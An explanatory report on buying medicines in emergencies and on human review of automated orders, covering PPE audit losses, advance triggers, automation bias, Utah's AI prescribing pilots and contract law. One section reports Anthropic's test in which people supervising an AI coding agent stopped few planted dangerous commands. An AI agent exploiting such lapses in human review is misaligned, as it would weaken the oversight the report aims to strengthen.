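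Splitting an order may raise transport costs, but a single huge delivery can be expensive to store. In *Government pays £436m in PPE storage penalties*, Kubiak reports that Britain spent £737 million on storing protective equipment between March 2020 and October 2021. Well over half of that was penalties for keeping goods in containers longer than planned. The National Audit Office's *DHSC annual report and accounts 2021-22* says that the health department also couldn't get at 5 billion stored items, which had cost £2.9 billion, to check their number and quality. Ordering software that relied on unchecked stock records could easily buy more of what the buyer already had.

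### Making the decisions beforehand

A framework contract fixes the terms for future purchases, so a hospital can order without first running a tender, but it doesn't necessarily reserve any goods. Britain had framework agreements for ventilators when the pandemic began. Hallett reports that officials asked the suppliers for available machines on 4 March 2020 and placed the first contracts on 9 March. By 12 March, they had largely exhausted what they could get through these agreements.

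Contracts that promise delivery can fail as well. Britain had arranged for suppliers to refill its pandemic stockpile of protective equipment at short notice and checked every six months that they could do so. It activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, but the suppliers couldn't deliver what they had promised because demand surged worldwide and countries restricted exports. Too much of the supply came from China, and there was no backup plan. A medicine buyer with three framework contracts has little protection if all three suppliers get the active ingredient from the same factory.

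Hospitals can also approve spending in advance for named medicines. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and finance staff might let the software buy up to two weeks' supply of norepinephrine at a time from three listed suppliers, at no more than 25% above the recent average price. The British Treasury set a similar price limit for protective equipment in 2020, but officials had too many offers to process and often failed to match the price data to the right products. Software could match prices to products if the hospital records product strengths and pack sizes consistently.

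Advance approvals need updating when an emergency grows beyond what they cover. From August 2020 the British testing programme could spend up to £25 million without asking the Treasury, but its costs kept rising and approval delays continued.

People should set these limits even if software acts on them. Torti, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Hospital Procurement*, describe dashboards in Singapore's hospitals that automatically reorder stock when it falls below a threshold. They warn against leaving the settings for emergency supplies entirely to algorithms. The warning is a sensible precaution rather than a finding, because their review relies on published material and has no data on how the automatic orders turned out.

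A cancellable order lets the review and the supplier's preparations run at the same time. In the earlier HIV example, the stock would last 175 days and delivery takes 180, so a ten-day review before ordering would lengthen the shortage from 5 days to 15. If the contract allows cancellation for 14 days, the country can order today and review afterwards, as long as the reviewers finish within that period. If cancelling costs $20,000 and reviewers cancel one order in twenty, the average cost is $1,000 an order.

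A paid option gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy a fixed amount at an agreed price. Suppose a hospital pays $5,000 a year for the right to buy 10,000 vials at $10 each, and the price in a shortage would be $25. Using the option would save $150,000, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 3.3% a year. If the supplier would deliver only half the vials in a shortage, the break-even chance doubles to 6.7%. The option would be more valuable if these calculations included the harm to patients when the hospital can't find vials at any price.

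### What rushed buying cost in 2020

British audits of protective equipment show how much money hurried buying can waste. Civil Service World's *DHSC writes off £8.7 billion spent on PPE* reports that the health department spent £12.1 billion in the first year of the pandemic and wrote off £8.7 billion of it. A later audit, covered in Civil Service World's *DHSC writes off almost £10bn of PPE*, put the loss at £9.9 billion out of £13.6 billion over two years.

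These totals overlap with each other and with Hallett's figure of almost £10 billion for the whole UK, so they can't be added together. The department's accounts for 2024–25 also disclosed losses on COVID-19 stock, but Dalton (2025), then a health minister, told Parliament that earlier accounts had already included the great majority of them.

Of the first £8.7 billion, £4.7 billion was lost because market prices fell after the department had bought the goods. The fall in prices did not make the goods any less useful. Another £673 million was spent on equipment that was unusable because of defects or other problems. Checking each order for mistakes might have prevented some of the spending on unusable equipment, but very little of the loss from falling prices, which came from buying at the same time as everyone else.

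Little of this evidence concerns medicines. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, reports a £3.5 billion write-down in 2021–22 on protective equipment, vaccines and medication that the department no longer intended to use. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was on medicines.

Quality checks fell far behind purchases. Britain had 12.6 billion items of PPE in stock in June 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* (2022). Of these, 2.9 billion had failed their first quality check and another 3.2 billion were still unchecked. Failing the first check didn't always make an item useless, and at that point the health department considered only 226 million of the failed items unsuitable for health and social care. By April 2022, 3.6 billion items were unsuitable for frontline services, according to Markson's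 *DHSC may not achieve value for money on 176 PPE contracts* (2022).

The buyers also ordered too much. Hallett found that most English hospitals had no system for recording how fast they used equipment, so analysts made cautious guesses that turned out far too high. Until May 2020, the main buying team couldn't track when its purchases would arrive. By June, the analysts' models showed that the team was on course to buy much more than Britain needed. The team could have acted on that forecast if its contracts had allowed it to cancel later deliveries, though many sellers would probably have refused such terms in April.

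In December 2020 and January 2021 the Treasury refused the department's requests for retrospective approval of spending, including £13 billion for protective equipment. The refusal led to irregularities in the department's accounts, but it couldn't bring back the money, which the department had already committed.

Slow buying also did damage. In June 2019 an expert committee advised Britain to buy 20 million gowns for its stockpile. The board responsible discussed the advice in October but did not start buying until February 2020. England, Scotland and Wales then had to buy gowns in an emergency, at higher cost and risk. In April 2020, Scotland's central store held less than one day's supply of long-sleeved gowns.

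Even after the crisis began, each offer of equipment had to pass through eight steps in order, and good offers took weeks. Hallett suggests officials could have done several steps at once. With enough people, eight checks that take a day each could be finished in one day instead of eight, without making any check less thorough.

A decision to buy can be right even if some of the spending is later written off. Britain paid for several new ventilator designs at once because it couldn't tell which would work, and wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it didn't use. More than 30,000 ventilators from all sources were available by August 2020. Hallett accepted that light oversight suited this programme, since its purpose was to try things quickly and some were bound to fail.

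No audit can show how many people would have died if Britain had bought more slowly, so we can't tell from the audits how much waste was worth accepting. But some of the waste did nothing to speed up supply. Better stock records, delivery tracking and coordination between teams would have reduced overbuying without making hospitals wait, so a medicine buyer should make these improvements first.

### When money moves on a trigger

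The World Bank has tested rules for emergency aid that were agreed in advance. It launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money had reached poor countries slowly during the Ebola crisis. One part worked like insurance. Donors paid premiums, investors bought bonds that would lose value in a severe outbreak, and poor countries would receive the money if the outbreak met fixed conditions.

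The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and there had to be at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending. More than one country had to have at least 20 deaths, and laboratories had to have confirmed over 20% of cases. An independent company also had to find that the number of cases was growing exponentially.

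| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The outbreak begins, by Euromoney's dating |
| 31 March 2020 | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 16 April | The independent company reports this, after two weeks of data |
| 27 April | The facility's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the countries |

Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* describes a four-month wait to learn whether the bonds would pay. The World Bank's ordinary lending started sooner, even though people had to approve it. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020) notes that the Bank approved its first emergency operations on 2 April, more than three weeks before the pandemic bond facility allocated anything.

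In the facility's defence, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, although countries that test few people also report few cases. The payout was also larger than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. The facility had a separate cash fund, which could pay within days of the steering body's approval and provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2019. The World Bank didn't renew the insurance after it expired in July 2020.

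The main fault was that the conditions measured harm that had already happened. A medicine buyer would make the same mistake by allowing emergency orders only after a stockout. A better trigger would be slack falling below one day, or a sudden rise in admissions for the infection the medicine treats.

The United Nations uses earlier triggers in what it calls anticipatory action. For floods and storms, it can release money based on a forecast. Outbreaks are harder to predict, so for cholera it uses current case counts and tries to stop an outbreak from spreading. *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026), guidance from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), describes the cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under that plan, the UN can release $750,000 up to four times in two years, each time for a different local outbreak.

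UN officials approve the plan, the projects and the budgets in advance, and the money goes out when the trigger is met. In the Congo, at least one of three measures (suspected cases, deaths, or cases per head of population) must stay at the highest alert level for three weeks in a row, and there must be one confirmed case.

Waiting three weeks reduces false alarms. If chance alone pushed a measure to an unusual level in one week out of ten, and the weeks were independent, it would do so three weeks running only once in a thousand. But some errors last longer than three weeks, such as when a clinic keeps misreporting cases. The wait also gives a real outbreak two more weeks to spread. Most hospitals can't wait three weeks, so a hospital could release a small part of the order after the first unusual week and more if the rise continues. The Red Cross already releases aid in stages, starting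 with hygiene campaigns when the risk rises and adding treatment points once cases pass a threshold.

OCHA accepts some false alarms, so it chooses aid that still helps people if no disaster follows. This approach works well for medicines. Clinics will use extra rehydration salts for ordinary diarrhoea even if cholera never arrives, while a rare antitoxin may expire unused. A buyer can therefore set a much lower trigger for ordering the salts than for the antitoxin.

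The benefits of anticipatory action are less certain. A review described in Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* found that few studies followed households beyond the immediate aftermath of a disaster, and none for more than six months. Anticipation Hub's *Pitfalls in generating evidence for AA and what to do about them* (2024), written by practitioners, acknowledges that the approach has yet to be proven more valuable than ordinary aid. These evaluations also cover packages of cash, supplies and services, so they can't show how well a trigger would work for buying medicines.

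Plans made in advance also go out of date. CARE, an aid organisation, says that most funding goes into designing these plans, and that few funders keep paying for training, monitoring triggers and managing stock. Anticipation Hub's *Closing the gap between planning and action* recommends practice exercises and renewing supply agreements. A hospital could run an exercise by entering a test order on a Saturday night, leaving it unanswered, and checking whether the second pharmacist gets the alert and whether the supplier would agree to make a small first delivery.

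## How can review be kept from becoming a formality?

A reviewer who approves every order causes delay without stopping any errors. A hospital can check for this by putting orders it knows are wrong in the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which paid software testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of people who review medicine orders, so the evidence here comes from diagnosis, prescribing and programming.

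### Why reviewers stop looking

Most held orders are correct. With the stricter flag in the earlier example, 85% of holds are false alarms. A reviewer with a dozen orders to clear each morning soon learns that approving is the quickest answer and usually the right one.

The harm from a wrong approval also takes longer to appear than the harm from a wrong hold. If a reviewer holds an order on Monday and the ward runs out on Thursday, everyone knows who held it. If the reviewer approves ten times too many vials, the surplus may not expire for two years, and the reviewer can point out that the software recommended that quantity.

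A study of a radiology case suggests that people attract more blame when they disagree with a machine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the Brown University study, in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when the researchers added that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

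A pharmacy reviewer may be blamed for releasing an order that the software flagged, and fear of that blame could make reviewers block too many orders, as it may have done at the American wholesalers. Whether this happens depends on whether managers are angrier about stockouts or about waste. A hospital should record how often the software's flags are wrong, so that anyone judging a reviewer who released a bad order knows if it followed many false alarms.

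### Automation bias

Automation bias and alert fatigue can both lead a reviewer to approve an order with an extra zero. A reviewer with automation bias can trust the software's quantity too much even on the first order of the day. A reviewer with alert fatigue has seen so many false warnings that they no longer take warnings seriously. Hiding the proposed quantity at first might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for alert fatigue, which calls for fewer false warnings.

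In the experiment most like ordering, experts estimated a quantity. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did push their answers further from the truth.

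A common measure of how far advice moves someone is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Giving the two similar weight is sensible when both are roughly right. But if a pharmacist thinks the hospital needs 2,100 vials and the software proposes 21,000 because it has confused boxes with vials, equal weights give 11,550, which is still more than five times the correct amount. When the gap is that large, the reviewer should look for the cause instead of choosing a number in between.

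Wrong advice can do far more damage than the 7% suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
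|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ordering software that hospitals would want to use makes serious mistakes much less often than 12 times in 40. Its reviewers would see fewer bad proposals but would also have less reason to suspect each one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Many approval screens add this kind of extra work, because approving an order takes one click while changing a quantity means opening another form and typing a reason.

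### Alert fatigue and approval rates

Hospitals have long dealt with alert fatigue from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of medicines. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Dismissing a warning is often right, for instance when the patient has taken the combination safely for years. But a doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may dismiss an important one without reading it.

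People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than from mistakes in the plan, but people clearly do object when the question seems worth their time.

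Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. To test the checking directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

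Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit, and a reviewer with hundreds of order lines could easily show the same decline.

If a pharmacy knows how many held orders are wrong, its approval rate can give a rough warning that reviewers are missing errors. The stricter flag holds 234 lines a month, of which 35 are wrong. A reviewer who approves 97% of them rejects only 7, and so catches at most a fifth of the errors.

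When reviewers catch fewer errors, the chance of error must be higher for review to be worth doing. For the earlier routine order, a reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.7%. A catch rate of 13.6% raises that threshold to 7%, and a catch rate of 5% raises it to 17%, which is higher than the 15% of held lines that are wrong. These thresholds are based on a reviewer who still blocks 5% of correct orders. Someone who approves nearly everything would block fewer, so the more likely outcome is a wasted hour and a misleading record of review.

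Some people stop approving each step an AI agent takes. According to Blockchain News's report on Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in. This works for a programmer who can undo a change, but a pharmacist who interrupts after the wholesaler has dispatched the goods is too late to stop the order.

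### Does requiring a reviewer give false assurance?

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks review often becomes a formality. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect. The requirement then makes faulty software look safe enough to adopt, and it helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the software does harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) describes a more everyday version of the problem, in which overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

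Green wants institutions, rather than individual overseers, to be mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could start. Similarly, before letting software place large orders, a hospital could require its medicines committee to look at measurements of how often reviewers catch bad orders.

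Experiments may make people look worse at review than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for pharmacists, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion they were given was wrong.

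Review also improved the orders in the classroom game run by Baek and colleagues. But the players had no queue of other orders waiting, and this is roughly the condition Green says overseers lack.

The case for leaving the checking to software is weaker for medicine orders than for computer commands, because a dangerous command is usually recognisable from its text, while nothing in the text of a medicine order shows that the last shipment is stuck at customs. In Anthropic's test with commands, people stopped only 6 that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Even so, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

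These replies show that review can work, which is consistent with Green's argument. A hospital that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether its own review works.

### Changing the screen and the task

A draft law that Utah officials published in November 2026, on AI in clinical care, is a useful guide to what a hospital shouldn't call review. According to Nonalgorithmic, meaningful review requires a licensed person to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes:

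- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs
- audits of outputs that patients have already received
- making sure the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- a veto, where silence from the clinician counts as approval
- review by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case

The draft concerns decisions about individual patients, not purchases. A pharmacy can still reasonably use audits and vetoes for small orders, as long as nobody counts them as review of large orders.

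The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the pharmacist enter their own estimate of the quantity, based on recent use, stock and open orders, before seeing the software's proposal. If the two differ by more than, say, 30%, the pharmacist has to find out why. The hospital can use these entries to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far the pharmacist moves from their own estimate toward the software's. A pharmacist whose final figure always matches the software's, even when their own estimate was very different, is probably approving orders without judging them.

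The evidence for having reviewers make their own estimate before seeing the AI's is indirect. In a second study of mock jurors, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, and 53% against one who had also read it beforehand, but this study measured blame rather than accuracy. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, all the experts made their own estimates first and the AI still swayed them, so the results don't show whether they would have done worse without that step. Making an estimate also takes a few minutes, which is a reason to ask for one only on large orders.

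The screen should show stock cover, the reason for the hold and the facts needed to check it. A message such as "this order would bring stock to 51 days, and the wholesaler has confirmed another order from yesterday" shows the reviewer where to look. A general explanation of why the software chose its quantity may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The most successful players in Baek and colleagues' game did see the model's reasons, but so did every player who saw its proposals before setting an order, so the game can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of seeing the proposals first.

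Changing or rejecting an order should also take no more clicks than approving it. This follows from the experiment with 2,784 people, and designing the interface this way costs almost nothing.

### Test orders, workloads and reasons

A pharmacy can test its reviewers by putting deliberately wrong orders in the queue, and this is the only remedy here that also measures whether the others work. Airports test screeners the same way, by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The pharmacy's software could copy an old order and add a zero to the quantity, or duplicate an order that is still open. It must keep these test orders from reaching a supplier. Anthropic did something similar by changing only the text on the testers' screens, so that approving the command ran nothing dangerous.

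Ten test orders a month would add only about 4% to the 234 holds in the earlier example, but the estimated catch rate takes time to become precise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 test orders, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points. After 100 tests, the margin is about 10 points. A hospital with several reviewers should pool their results at first and not judge anyone on a month's tests.

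Reviewers should know that some orders are tests, but not which ones. Some of the tests should be correct orders that look unusual, such as a large order during a real outbreak. Otherwise a reviewer can get a perfect score by rejecting every unusual order.

A cap on workloads should help, because the testers' catch rate fell sharply. The 50-request mark doesn't transfer directly, since a programmer may decide on a command in seconds and an order takes 20 minutes to check properly. A hospital could find its own limit by comparing reviewers' catch rates on test orders that arrive early and late in a shift. It also needs a stricter flag, a second reviewer or the timeout rules described earlier to handle orders above the cap, because leaving them to wait would protect the reviewer's attention but put patients at risk.

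Recording reasons lets the hospital learn which changes were worth making. Each reason should be a fact that someone can check later, such as "supplier confirmed by phone that the shipment is delayed until the 14th", rather than "clinical judgment". The hospital should also ask for a short reason for approvals, at least for a random sample, because requiring reasons only for rejections gives reviewers an incentive to approve.

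Utah's first AI prescribing pilot shows the value of recording when reviewers disagree with the AI's recommendations and when they think it referred a case unnecessarily. The system, made by the company Doctronic, recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information for the rest. They also judged that 31% of the cases it had referred to a physician didn't need one. An ordering team that recorded only the AI recommendations it rejected would miss unnecessary referrals like these. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has begun an independent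 review.

### Loosening review as a record builds

Reviewers tire less when they have fewer orders to check, so it makes sense to stop reviewing orders that the software reliably gets right. Utah does this in stages for prescriptions. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's app prescribe acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar plan for Legion, whose system renews certain psychiatric medicines.

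| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Legion: psychiatric renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | First 100 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Review afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Sampling | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month | A random sample each month |

To move up a stage, Nolla's system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who shouldn't get the drug (a "hard stop"), according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

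A hundred clean cases prove less than one might expect. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a reviewer finds no errors in n orders, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, assuming the reviewer would have caught any error. If the reviewer catches only a share s of errors, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (s × n).

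| Orders with no error found | Upper bound if the reviewer catches every error | Upper bound if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

If reviewers caught errors at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, they could find none in 100 orders even if about 22% of the orders contained errors. A hospital should therefore use test orders to check its reviewers before it starts counting orders with no reported errors, because inattentive reviewers will make the software look more reliable than it is.

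In the earlier hospital group, 0.5% of order lines are seriously wrong. Software with that error rate would have a 61% chance of making no errors in 100 orders, and an 8% chance of making none in 500. But a buyer may not need an error rate that low. Reviewing the routine order stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 1.7%. About 180 orders without an error are enough to show that the rate is below that, or about 300 if the reviewer catches 60% of errors.

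The count should include only orders that could have exposed the error being checked for. Suppose 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all 10. The app could still be missing as many as 26% of such patients. Five hundred saline orders from quiet months are similarly weak evidence of how the software will order norepinephrine in a shortage. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A medicine buyer could test its software on old orders, including many from past outbreaks and shortages.

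The buyer also has to set the number in advance. If software with a 3% error rate gets five separate attempts to complete 100 orders without an error, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once. After a failure, the buyer should find and correct the cause before starting again, and should take the failed attempt into account when judging the next one.

Once a hospital reviews only a sample of orders, the sample has to be large enough to reveal a new problem. If the hospital sends 1,000 orders a month and checks 10% of them, and a software update causes errors in 1% of orders, the month's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one error. Any serious error should bring back full review for that type of order. So should a new model or record system, because the earlier results came from software the hospital no longer uses. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget,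 warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

A country that places 12 large orders of HIV medicines a year would need 15 years to build a record of 180 clean orders, and its software would change many times before then. So the country should keep a person reviewing each large order.

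## Who answers for an automated order, and what does the law require?

A buyer is usually responsible for an order its software sends, even if the quantity is wrong and nobody reviewed it. The European Union's AI Act probably doesn't require a person to review ordinary medicine purchases, but public buyers' own rules often require a named official to approve spending above a set value. None of the legal texts here deals specifically with buying medicines, so applying them to a pharmacy's order takes some interpretation.

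### Does a mistaken order bind the buyer?

The legal text that most directly covers automated orders is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template for national legislation and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under Article 5 of the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. Under Article 7, if the buyer and supplier have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, they follow that procedure. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. In the guide published with the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled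 its settings and who benefited. A hospital that rents ordering software would normally be the user, even if the vendor runs it.

Article 8 contains a limited exception. The supplier can't rely on the order if two things are true:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected what the software did
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it

The exception is optional. UNCITRAL printed Article 8 in square brackets, so a country can enact the rest of the Model Law without it, and a buyer and supplier can agree that it won't apply to them.

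It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. An overview by UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, has no column for it and so lists no enactments, though such tables can lag behind national legislation. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth adopted a template in September 2025 to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law, but that template is not an enactment either. For now, most disputes will depend on a country's ordinary contract law, including its rules on mistakes.

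### A tenfold error

In the earlier example, the hospital needed 2,100 vials and the software ordered 2,100 boxes of ten. At $10 a vial, the bill is $210,000 instead of $21,000. The order is the hospital's under Article 7, and the hospital can escape it under Article 8 only if it meets both conditions.

The first depends on what a reasonable hospital would have expected, not on what this one expected. A hospital would have a good case if the mix-up had never happened before, but a poor one if the software had confused boxes with vials last month and nobody had corrected the setting.

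The second condition depends on what the supplier could see. If the hospital has ordered about 210 boxes every three weeks for two years, an order for 2,100 should look wrong. The supplier has a better defence if the hospital is a new customer, or if an epidemic is spreading and other hospitals are also placing very large orders. It probably isn't enough to show that the supplier's software accepted the order overnight, because the condition also covers what the supplier should have known.

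Article 8 covers programming faults, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, but not typing errors. If a pharmacist had added the extra zero by hand, the hospital would have to rely on other law. A careless approval could also weaken the hospital's case, because it is hard to argue that nobody could have expected an order a pharmacist had read and released.

If the hospital's objection succeeds, there may be no contract, but the hospital will still need 2,100 vials of the antibiotic. It should send a corrected order at the same time as the objection to reduce the risk of running out.

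### Agreeing on the risk beforehand

A hospital and its supplier can settle most of this in their own contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which they are drafting for the European Law Institute together with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

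The draft starts from the same principle as the Model Law, that the party using the software bears the effects of what it does. It then gives four options for unexpected outcomes:

| Option | When the hospital is not bound | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The order meets the contract's definition of an unexpected outcome | Nothing more |
| B | The hospital could not reasonably have expected the order, and both sides agree to set it aside | Notify the supplier promptly |
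| C | The order meets the definition | Notify the supplier promptly that it rejects the order, or that it accepts it anyway |
| D | The order meets the definition | Notify the supplier promptly, or remain bound |

Option B gives the hospital little protection if the supplier refuses to agree. A supplier may dislike option C, because the hospital could keep the surplus if prices had risen and reject it if they had fallen. Option D seems a fair compromise for medicines, but it works only if the hospital notices the mistake quickly. An audit a week later may not catch it in time, so somebody should compare each day's confirmations from the supplier with normal quantities.

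The definition matters as much as the option. One of the three definitions that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner propose covers any action outside the contract's limits. If the contract capped each order at 500 boxes, the order for 2,100 would clearly qualify, and nobody would have to argue about what was reasonable.

Along with these protections, another clause makes each side promise that its software's settings match the contract. If the hospital never entered the 500-box limit, it might escape the order but still owe the supplier compensation for breaking that promise. The contract may also list which systems each side can use. Under one version, a hospital that switches to an unlisted system is responsible for the effects of that system's orders, must pay for the supplier's losses and can't object to unexpected outcomes. A hospital should therefore check its supply contracts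 before replacing its ordering model.

### Does the AI Act require a reviewer?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The developer must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

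Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ordering software might therefore satisfy Article 14 without a review of every order if it worked within set limits, alerted staff to problems and had a stop button. The button would have to take effect before the supplier shipped the goods.

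These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed even if the standards are late again.

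A high-risk system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If ordering software were high-risk, a national medicines agency would have to make its existing system comply by 2030, while a private hospital that left its system unchanged might never have to.

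### Is medicine buying on the high-risk list?

Annex III doesn't mention buying medicines. Three of its entries come closest:

| Entry | What it covers | Software that buys medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Point 2, critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Not covered, as medicine supply isn't listed |
| Point 5(a), public services | Judging whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, and granting or withdrawing them | Probably not covered if it only restocks a pharmacy |
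| Point 5(d), emergencies | Sorting emergency calls, dispatching first responders and triaging patients | Probably not covered |

A simple reorder rule is even less likely to be covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act has a separate high-risk category for certain regulated products, including some medical devices. But software that restocks a pharmacy without advising on patients' treatment is unlikely to be a medical device.

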